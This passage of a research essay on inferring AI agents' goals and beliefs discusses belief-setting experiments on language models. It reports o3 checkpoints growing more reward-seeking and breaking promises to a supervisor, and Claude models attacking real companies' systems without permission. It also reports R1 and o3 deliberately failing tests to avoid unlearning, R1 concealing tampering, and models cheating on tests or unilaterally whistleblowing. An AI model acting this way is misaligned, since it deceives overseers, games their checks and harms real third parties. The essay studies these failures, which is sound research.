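Letting the agent influence the state also works. If A and B each have a lever that puts the coin in the middle for certain, A should pull it, because a sure coin is worth 1 and its best option without the lever is worth 0.9. B should leave it alone, because pulling it would get B 0.2 instead of 0.9. This kind of influence is the exception in Karni's proof. The test requires an agent that understands levers, which a network trained only to run and jump does not.

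Economists long believed this was the only exception. Baccelli (2019) disputes that in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, and Lu (2019) provides a counterexample in *Bayesian Identification*. Lu shows that an observer can identify both an agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities from how often it makes each choice, provided the observer sees these frequencies both when the agent has one source of information and when it has a more informative one. A single source is enough if the observer already knows how its signals depend on the state.

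The clue in the coin example shows how this can work. Suppose the clue appears in every level where the coin is in the middle and in one of every 36 levels where it is at the end. A then expects to see the clue in 12.5% of levels and B in about 51%. Both go to the middle when the clue appears and right when it doesn't, so an observer can count how often an agent goes to the middle and compare that with these two figures.

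But the comparison reveals the agent's beliefs only if its expectations match the real frequencies. According to Tsakas, Lu's method uses observed choice frequencies to estimate how likely the agent thinks the signals are. This may be reasonable for an experienced loan officer, but not for an agent that has just undergone a distribution shift. A coin-seeker that goes wrong does so because its expectations no longer match the levels it is playing.

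An older approach is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different, for example if the chance of an event were 0.3. Tsakas traces several versions of this approach, including one in which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) had the agent compare lotteries in different states. Tsakas finds such methods cumbersome because they depend on hypothetical choices. With an AI system, it may be possible to actually change the belief through the system's prompt, training or internal activity.

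### Has the intervention really set a belief?

One objection is that describing an intervention as setting a belief already assumes that we can tell what the agent believes. The experimenter has changed text, weights or activity in a network. To say that this change gave the agent a probability of 0.3, we have to know what it means for this agent to have a probability of 0.3, and the dispute was partly about what the agent believes.

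In the coin example, suppose an experimenter tries to set the agent's probability of the end to 0.3, and the agent goes to the middle. A would do this if the intervention worked as intended. But the intervention might instead have acted as evidence, multiplying the agent's odds by some factor. The factor that takes A from 0.9 to 0.3 is 1/21. The same factor takes B to 1/22, and B then prefers the middle by 7 to 3, exactly as A does. If the agent goes right, it may be B with its belief at 0.3, or A with a belief that the intervention barely changed. The experimenter therefore can't tell A from B by where the agent goes without establishing what it believes after the intervention.

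Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) meet the same problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they try to label examples of deception by language models. To call a statement strategically deceptive, a researcher has to say what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no determinate answer. They recommend putting a model in closely related situations that should change its beliefs and measuring how its actions change. But they warn that a prompt may genuinely change what a model believes or only make it play a part, and that it is often unclear which.

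I think the objection is right about what a single test can show, but belief-setting is still useful. An experimenter can check the belief through other behaviour that doesn't depend on the disputed goals. If an intervention made an agent think that the coin is probably in the middle, it should also change how the agent answers questions about the coin, or how it acts when it can gain something by predicting the coin's position but can never collect the coin. An intervention that changed only where the agent runs would look more like a change of goal.

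Tsakas's solution to the economists' problem is a precise version of this. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is settled she has no reason to care which he was given. So we can use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Since the overall chance of getting the drug is 0.5, she must give recovery a probability of 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since he has a 0.5 chance of getting the placebo, she thinks he has a 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

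The method relies on assumptions that her choices cannot confirm. She must care about the drug only for its effect on his health, accept that the chance of getting it is 50%, and believe that a placebo would not change his prospects. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend.

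A check on an AI system's beliefs would make the same kind of swap. The assumption that the agent has no stake in a side question is still about its goals, but it is weaker than the assumption that the agent wants the coin.

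## Belief tests on language models

A language model takes in text, so an experimenter can try to change what it believes and then see whether its behaviour changes too. This was not possible with the CoinRun agent, which could not be told that the coin had moved. Three investigations from 2026 tried such tests on language models. One trained models on invented documents, one edited the record of a task partway through, and one rewrote the prompt. In each case, the hardest part was establishing how the change had affected the model's beliefs.

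### Serving the grader or serving the user

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automated grader scores. This could produce a model that tries to do what its users and developers want, or one that tries to do whatever the grader rewards. The two behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right things, as an end-seeker and a coin-seeker do when the coin is at the end of every level.

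In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure this by changing that belief and observing how much the behaviour shifts to match.

The researchers instilled beliefs about the grader through synthetic document finetuning, which means training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers written as if a claim were true. They didn't state the claims in the prompt because the claims were false and often odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A model might not believe such a statement, or might take it for a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. The documents describe what graders or companies prefer but never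 show an AI model acting on those preferences, since the model might then copy what it had read.

Instilling one belief is not enough to show that a model is seeking the grader's approval. Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, to ordinary for-loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the training may only have made comprehensions more salient.

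Belief transfer did happen in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

To deal with this, Højmark and colleagues finetune two copies of the same model on opposite claims. Call the grader G, a second authority (such as the users) D, comprehensions f and for-loops ¬f. The first copy learns that G prefers f and D prefers ¬f. The second learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, then

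grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Both copies read about comprehensions and loops in equal measure. If the reading simply makes comprehensions more salient, both rates should go up by about the same amount, and the subtraction removes the effect. Belief transfer is also much less likely, because the first copy has learned outright that D wants loops. A model that served D would write fewer comprehensions in the first copy than in the second, so its gap would be negative. (When they average over tasks, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate that starts near 0 or 1 has little room to move.)

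The gap measures only how much more the model follows the grader than it follows D, so it can grow because the model follows the grader more or because it follows D less.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law.

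Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. This helps show whether the grader gained influence or the others lost it. If only users had lost influence, the model should also have shifted from users towards the EU law. The grader must therefore have gained influence, unless users, the leadership and the EU law all lost it together.

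The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown at only 0.17.

The trend could also reflect a gain in capability, if the early checkpoint's goal of pleasing the grader was just as strong but it recalled the grader's preferences less often while writing code. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled these preferences almost perfectly, which is the kind of separate check on a belief that the previous section recommended. But the later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. On ten of the evaluations, the latest checkpoint mentioned them in about 11% of the answers with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1% for the earliest.

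Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap still grew against each of the other authorities, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of those ten evaluations. The result counts against the capability explanation, but it is based on a small and unusual set of answers.

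### Keeping a promise

Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by using a certain tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

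| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would break its promise more often in the second condition than in the first. A model that valued keeping its word for its own sake would rarely break it in either condition. The late checkpoint kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and usually broke it otherwise, so it fits neither description.

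After either kind of training, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general. Someone who had trained only one copy might have attributed the whole drop to the belief about the grader. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

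### Models with known dispositions

To test whether the gap measures what it is supposed to, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other evaluations, it failed for the version trained to please users, which on average sided slightly more with the grader than with users.

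They blame the user-pleasing version of the model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and they think the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Their checks only partly support the second point. When asked directly whom it served, this version named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their authorities 99% and 94% of the time. But when it had to act on conflicting requests, it sided with users in 72% of cases, about as often as the others sided with the grader (67%) and the leadership (70%). So the method may underestimate how much a model cares about users.

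For the other validation, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had picked up cheating less thoroughly.

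These experiments support the claim that o3 became more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, at least on fairly simple coding tasks and in one training run. The evidence for the trend is stronger than the evidence for the size of any single gap. Every checkpoint was finetuned on the same documents, so if those about the grader were more convincing than those about users, this could distort each gap but would be less likely to produce the trend. The method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. It also assumes that the finetuning changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters, which Højmark and colleagues did not test broadly.

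### A model that said it was in a simulation

Anthropic had to explain, after the fact, the break-ins at real companies mentioned in the first section. The Claude models were working on cybersecurity exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first judged the models' behavior to be close to an honest mistake, relying on their written reasoning, which repeatedly described the systems as simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

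The change of mind came mostly from the case of Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, that judgment appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

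This resembles showing that the CoinRun agent can recognise a displaced coin after all, and it makes a plain lack of ability an unlikely explanation. Still, the separate copies had the advantage of being asked the question. A model may be able to answer a question about realism yet fail to raise it in the middle of a long task.

Other evidence suggested that the model's stated belief depended on more than the facts. Investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on its harmful plan, and later fell almost to zero. The model was twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance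 of harm and they asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

### More evidence that the target was real

Anthropic then tested the belief by resampling, which means going back to a chosen point in a transcript, editing what the model has just seen, and letting it continue many times. Investigators added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with harmful actions stayed near 45%.

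If the model acted only because it thought nothing real was at stake, such a large change in belief should have changed what it did. But the belief may not have changed that much, because a model that says a target "might" be real may still think it very unlikely. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5% and, when pressed, lowered it to 1 or 2%.

A different measure of the same belief changed far less. When investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said they would or might in 10% of the unedited continuations and 17% of those with added signs of realism. These figures combine results from this point and an earlier one, and their margins of error overlap. The edit may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed.

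The model did respond to a stronger edit. When investigators added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model stopped using its original route to carry out the plan in every continuation. In 22% of them, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

So whether the target was real made a difference only when there was no room left for doubt. Agent B in the previous section similarly kept moving right until its probability that the coin was there fell below 0.1. The verdict of a belief test therefore depends partly on how strong the evidence is. A test that sets a belief to certainty would make Mythos 5 look as if it had made an innocent mistake, while weaker evidence makes it look willing to run a serious risk of harming people.

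Even the complete stop does not show that the model cared about real victims. A model that cared only about finishing the exercise might also leave a public system alone, because it would no longer expect to find the solution there. Either motive could also lead it to look for a simulated substitute.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

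Biased reasoning makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from a wrong goal or a lack of capability. Belief tests assume that one can correct a model's belief and then see how it acts on its goal. If a model believes it is in a simulation partly because this lets it continue, the correction may not last. For example, when investigators showed an unreleased research model from another of the incidents only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never tried to attack the real targets, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

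Mythos 5's own recent actions may also have made it more likely to continue in the same way. Investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. Neither a fixed goal nor a fixed belief predicts this difference.

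### The belief that mattered to Opus 4.7

In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the system of a company that it knew was real. When investigators asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise and the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

Edits that made the company look more real had almost no effect. Opus 4.7 acted on the system in about 69% of unedited continuations and 67% of those with an added record of a long-established business. Adding a notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A more forceful message from the operator forbidding access lowered the rate to zero.

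Someone who had tried only the realism edit might have concluded that Opus 4.7 did not care whether it harmed real companies. But the edit failed because it told the model something it already believed. A belief test can show that a false belief, rather than a wrong goal, caused a failure only if the experimenter has correctly guessed which belief was false.

However, the mistaken belief does not fully excuse Opus 4.7. When investigators asked who had authorised it to test a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. But in replays of key moments, its reasoning considered permission only 1.5% of the time. It could apparently have corrected the error by checking whether it had permission, and Anthropic counts its failure to do so as reckless.

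### How far to trust the replays

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about resampling. Edited text and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. A continuation that begins partway through also inherits the model's earlier actions, so some of its misbehaviour may carry over from them. The investigators used other language models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. They are more confident in the differences between conditions than in the rates themselves.

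An experiment on the research model shows why a comparison condition is useful. Near the end of its transcript, the model had recognised a real company and backed off. When investigators replayed that point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. They then wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning. The model backed off every time when the opening stated that the situation was real, never when it stated that the situation was a simulation, and 14% of the time when it was neutral. The increase from 5.5% to 14% suggests that inserting text can have some effect whatever the text says.

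Writing a model's reasoning for it comes closer to setting a belief than adding evidence does. But a model that continues from "this is real" may just be extending the reasoning it was given, as it would continue a story. The contrast between 100% and zero shows that the statement controls the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model believes the statement.

Anthropic withdrew a verdict that relied on the models' statements, but it says it still generally trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience with the first two. That ranking is defensible, but in this case the less familiar methods exposed the problem with the first verdict.

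### Taking away reasons one at a time

Aditya and Gerson, in the MATS research training programme, investigated why models did suspicious things, work they call model forensics. Their main method was to change the prompt or the files the model reads.

In one scenario, a company asks Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to potential investors. The company's documents include a legal review, which reveals that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs the model "blew the whistle", usually by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

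They then removed possible reasons for whistleblowing. Taking out the ethically troubling content cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Changes aimed at the legal risk or the harm to investors each reduced it by roughly 10 points. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

Some causes had no clear effect until others were removed. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the whistleblowing rate in the original scenario (65% against 59%, a difference that could have been chance). With several other causes removed, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change cut whistleblowing from 19% to 3%.

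For example, suppose a model can speak up for any of three reasons, each of which independently leads it to do so with probability 0.6. With all three present, it speaks up with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Removing one reason lowers this to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, a drop of about 10 points. Removing the same reason after the other two are gone lowers the probability from 60% to zero, even though the reason is equally strong in both cases.

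This limits what one can conclude when an edit has no effect. Mythos 5 went ahead despite the added signs of realism, but it still had other reasons to do so, including instructions stating that it had no internet access and its own earlier reasoning that everything was simulated. An experimenter would have to remove those too before concluding that realism had little influence.

Kimi's own explanations poorly reflected which reason mattered most. When asked to justify its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in every case where it blew the whistle, legal compliance in 97%, and ethical concerns, the third most common reason, in 84%. But removing the ethical content had the largest effect. When Aditya and Gerson made the model rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments.

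### Failing a test on purpose

Another case looked at first like self-preservation. A model takes an arithmetic test and reads a document stating that any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will have to undergo "unlearning". DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. When low scores triggered these consequences instead, it scored below 50% only about 1% of the time, so lack of skill doesn't explain the bad results.

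R1's reasoning suggested a more innocent explanation, because R1 often seemed unsure whether the user wanted it to do well and sometimes decided that it was supposed to fail. Aditya and Gerson tried to remove this confusion without telling it to do its best. In one version, they cut a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers, and lengthened the document. In another, they moved the passage into a log of past changes, so that the model could infer that the consequences still applied but that the user had not meant it to see them.

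With the interventions combined, deliberate failure fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all the behaviour in both models, though they were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

A researcher familiar with earlier experiments on o3 disputed this in the discussion of the post. The researcher said those experiments, which included further variations, showed that confusion did not explain o3's behaviour and gave evidence that it was seeking deployment. The researcher also argued that some combination of edits will almost always make bad behaviour disappear, and that models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted what they were going to do anyway.

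The two researchers replied that they had designed the changes to target R1's confusion and then used them in their first attempt on o3, rather than searching for edits that worked. But they accepted that they had not investigated o3 rigorously, that their result could mislead readers, and that they should have discussed the earlier evidence or left o3 out.

The reply answers the charge of trying edits until one succeeded, but it doesn't establish that the edits changed only the model's view of what the user wanted. Removing the sentence about deployment also makes deployment less prominent, which could weaken a wish to be deployed. A model that finds the consequences in a log of deleted material might doubt that they are real or suspect a trap. So the edits might also have stopped an o3 that wanted to be deployed from deliberately failing. The earlier evidence is a good reason to leave the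 question open for o3, but R1's visible confusion makes the innocent explanation more convincing for R1.

### Knowing what an edit changed

The dispute over o3 is a practical example of the previous section's objection that an experimenter may not know how an intervention affected a belief.

An edit may fail to change the intended belief. Aditya and Gerson told R1 plainly that the aim was to measure its maximum mathematical ability, but it still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning often acknowledged the statement but gave more weight to the document about consequences. Someone who looked only at the rate might have assumed that the model now understood what the user wanted, and taken the deliberate failures as evidence of self-preservation.

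An intervention may also change more than the belief it targets. In another of their scenarios, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking questions that often received wrong answers, and it could cheat by opening the file containing the number. When they presented the task as a casual game rather than a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also became more inclined to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the drop may understate how much the seriousness of the test mattered.

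New information can be hard to distinguish from an instruction. The notice forbidding access may have corrected Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission. It may equally have been an order that the model obeyed, having had no firm belief about permission beforehand. If so, the original behaviour would look less like an honest mistake.

Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the model's reasoning as a check on every edit, and in one case they used it to choose between two explanations. R1 had found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with a test to keep models from being used in weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human developer. R1 might have wanted to act consistently with its earlier self, or it might have found the copy more believable than the developer.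 In its reasoning, it expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so a difference in trust was unlikely to explain the result. The check is reliable only if the reasoning is, though, and Mythos 5 shows that a model's stated beliefs can be misleading.

They also recommend changing the same belief through several unrelated edits. If the edits have different side effects but all change the behaviour in the same direction, the shared belief becomes the more likely cause. This works less well if all the edits also weaken the rival motive, as both changes to the arithmetic test may have done.

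The contrastive design of Højmark and colleagues offers more protection because it swaps two claims and keeps the rest of the material similar. One could adapt the arithmetic test in a similar way by varying what the user wants independently of which score leads to deployment.

| What the user wants | Score needed for deployment | Model that seeks deployment | Model that follows the user's wishes |
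|---|---|---|---|
| High score | High | Does well | Does well |
| Low score | Low | Fails on purpose | Fails on purpose |
| High score | Low | Fails on purpose | Does well |
| Low score | High | Does well | Fails on purpose |

Only the last two rows distinguish the motives. The version in which low scores triggered unlearning corresponds roughly to the first row, so it could show that the models were able to do arithmetic but not why they had failed. The clarified versions were attempts at the third row. Adding the fourth would help because each motive should produce the opposite result there from the one it produces in the third, and an edit that merely made models less likely to fail on purpose could not produce both patterns.

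Even this would measure only which motive was stronger. A model with a weak wish to be deployed might still do what the user wanted in every row. Similarly, a model that cares about the grader can have a negative grader gap if it cares about users more.

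## Requiring one goal across environments

When a test contradicts an observer's description of an agent, the observer can usually adjust the description to fit. The invariance criterion makes this harder because one goal has to account for the agent's behaviour in every environment in the set.

The criterion has to restrict beliefs too, because an observer who could ascribe new beliefs in every environment could make any goal fit the agent's behavior. The rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it believes must stay the same across environments. Requiring the beliefs themselves to stay the same would be too strict, since an agent that sees a different level should believe different things about it. A goal G and a belief rule B pass if, in every environment in the set, an agent with goal G and the beliefs that B produces there would do what the real agent does.

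Suppose an agent collects one displaced coin and runs past another. Under this criterion, the explanation must be a rule that can be checked against both levels, such as "it recognises coins only beside a wall". It isn't enough to say that the agent happened to notice the first coin and miss the second.

### What has to vary

Philosophers of science have used a similar idea to say what makes a good explanation. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalization can explain something without being a law of nature if it would continue to hold under a suitable range of changes. He treats invariance as relative to a range of changes and as a matter of degree.

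When testing whether a generalization is invariant, it matters which conditions change. One of Woodward's examples is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. This would have remained true whatever the position of Mars or the air pressure in Paris, but those are only background conditions. A proper test changes something the generalization mentions. Putting a penny in Clinton's pocket would not have turned it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin is a dime.

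Observers could learn little about the agent's goal from CoinRun's varied training levels, for the same reason. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels with different layouts and obstacles, and the generalization "the agent goes to the coin" held throughout. But the coin was in the same position relative to the end wall in every training level, and the generalization failed when that position changed.

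Invariance comes in degrees, so "the agent goes to the coin" need not be treated as simply false. It describes the agent's behavior in levels where the coin is beside the end wall, but "the agent goes right" describes its behavior in those levels and many others.

### Inferring rewards from several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning provides a more precise version of the criterion. Researchers observe an agent and try to work out what reward it is maximising, but observing it in one environment is rarely enough to tell. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the resulting ambiguity into two kinds.

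Representational unidentifiability arises because there are many ways to write down the same incentives. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states will make the same choices as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policies are best in any environment. Amin and Singh call such reward functions behaviourally equivalent and compare choosing between them to choosing between dollars and cents. They also count an agent that gets the same reward everywhere as a case of representational unidentifiability. Every policy is equally good for such an agent, so no behaviour can rule this case out.

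Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions both fit what the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze the agent's route shows that y is rewarding, and in another the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

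The last maze also gives a lower bound on the value of y relative to x. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, and the agent can stay on a square and keep collecting its reward. Then settling on y after 4 steps is better than settling on x after 11 only if y is worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

The general method works by elimination. In each environment, the agent's chosen action must be at least as good for it as any alternative, which gives a set of inequalities that its reward function has to satisfy. Write Kᵢ for the set of reward functions that satisfy the inequalities from environment i. If the agent has one unchanged reward function, that function must lie in all of these sets at once:

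K = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Each new environment therefore either shrinks K or leaves it as it was.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who fully controls the dynamics (where each action leads from each state) can remove experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair it prefers. Repeating this among the preferred states finds the best state, and repeating it among the others finds the worst.

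In each of the other states, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth p, so a state's value is the p at which the agent is indifferent between the two options. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, fewer than 30 environments would be enough.

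Changing an environment's dynamics can reveal preferences that longer observation in a fixed environment would miss, because the agent may never have to choose between two particular states there. A related result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* is that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, if the agent has an incentive to keep some randomness in its choices.

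Amin and Singh's result depends on the strong assumption that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, however strange the new dynamics. The agent therefore can't have false beliefs that make it act suboptimally.

### Goals that belong to a setting

Shah and colleagues define consistency with a goal separately for each setting, so a system's behaviour may be consistent with different goals in training and in testing. As a result, they write, "there is no unique revealed objective", meaning that no single goal best describes what the system actually does. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted two goals in training and only one in the test, and their definition does not require anyone to decide which goal the agent had all along.

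This is a cautious way to describe behaviour, but a goal ascribed only for settings already observed cannot be used to predict behaviour in a new one. Prediction is a large part of why anyone would want to ascribe a goal to an AI system. In each of their own examples, Shah and colleagues also name a wrong goal that fits the behaviour in both training and testing, so in practice they apply a weak form of the invariance criterion, with two settings.

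### Shields, partners, keys and cheese

Shah and colleagues' *Monster Gridworld* is a useful test of the criterion because the intended behaviour changes with the situation. The agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the shield and the monster. So the best policy is to concentrate on collecting shields while there are monsters, then on collecting apples.

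Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In such episodes, an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only while monsters remain. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters partway through, then kept collecting shields even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields after the monsters were gone only about as often as an agent moving at random.

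However, the agents with short training did shift somewhat from shields to apples after the monsters had gone. Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of the spectrum between "shields always" and "shields only while monsters remain". Neither of these goals, taken strictly, passes the invariance test. (The results are averages over eight agents, so it's also possible that some had nearly the intended goal and others hardly changed at all.)

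A goal that gives some weight to shields for their own sake could pass. The intended goal could also pass if combined with a rule that the agent always expects more monsters. An agent that had rarely seen a grid without monsters would naturally expect more of them.

The agent's inventory holds at most ten shields, which offers a way to separate these two descriptions. An agent that collects shields for protection has no use for an eleventh, but one that values picking them up might still go after it. The test would be imperfect, because a full inventory may be too unfamiliar for the agent to know what to do.

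The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres raises a different problem, which is that more than one goal fits its behaviour in both training and the test. "Follow the partner" fits the test but not all of the training, because the partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training episode and the agent continued in the order it had seen. "Repeat the route that the partner showed" fits both. So does "visit the spheres in the right order", if the agent's rule is that the partner is always right. The penalties it received were evidence that the partner was wrong, but this goal still fits if the agent's rule ignores penalties.

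It would help to know how the agent behaves when it has never had a partner. If it uses penalties to work out the right order in that case, the second description would need a rule that penalties change the agent's beliefs only when there is no partner. The first would need an additional goal for when there is no route to repeat. Both descriptions would then have an added condition, so the criterion would not favour either.

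In *Keys and Chests*, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

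An agent that wanted to open chests, but believed that keys were always scarce, would also collect too many keys. This combination of goal and belief passes the test only if the agent still believes keys are scarce when the screen is full of spare ones. That is awkward, but so is a detail for the explanation that the agent wanted keys. The game displays the keys that the agent is carrying in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. Even if it wanted keys, it also failed to tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

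Langosco and colleagues also trained new agents in the maze where the cheese had always been in the top right-hand corner. This time they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer reliably reached the cheese.

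Presumably these agents had learned something like "head for the top right and get the cheese there". If so, neither "reach the corner" nor "get the cheese" would describe them across all mazes.

### One ranking in 276 environments

These cases involve one or two changes each. Brown and Young tested the stability of goals on a much larger scale, using 108 agents they had trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object.

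Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that none of the agents had trained on.

Training did not require the agents to choose between such objects consistently. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the scores of objects A and B are a and b, the agent should prefer A with probability

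1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

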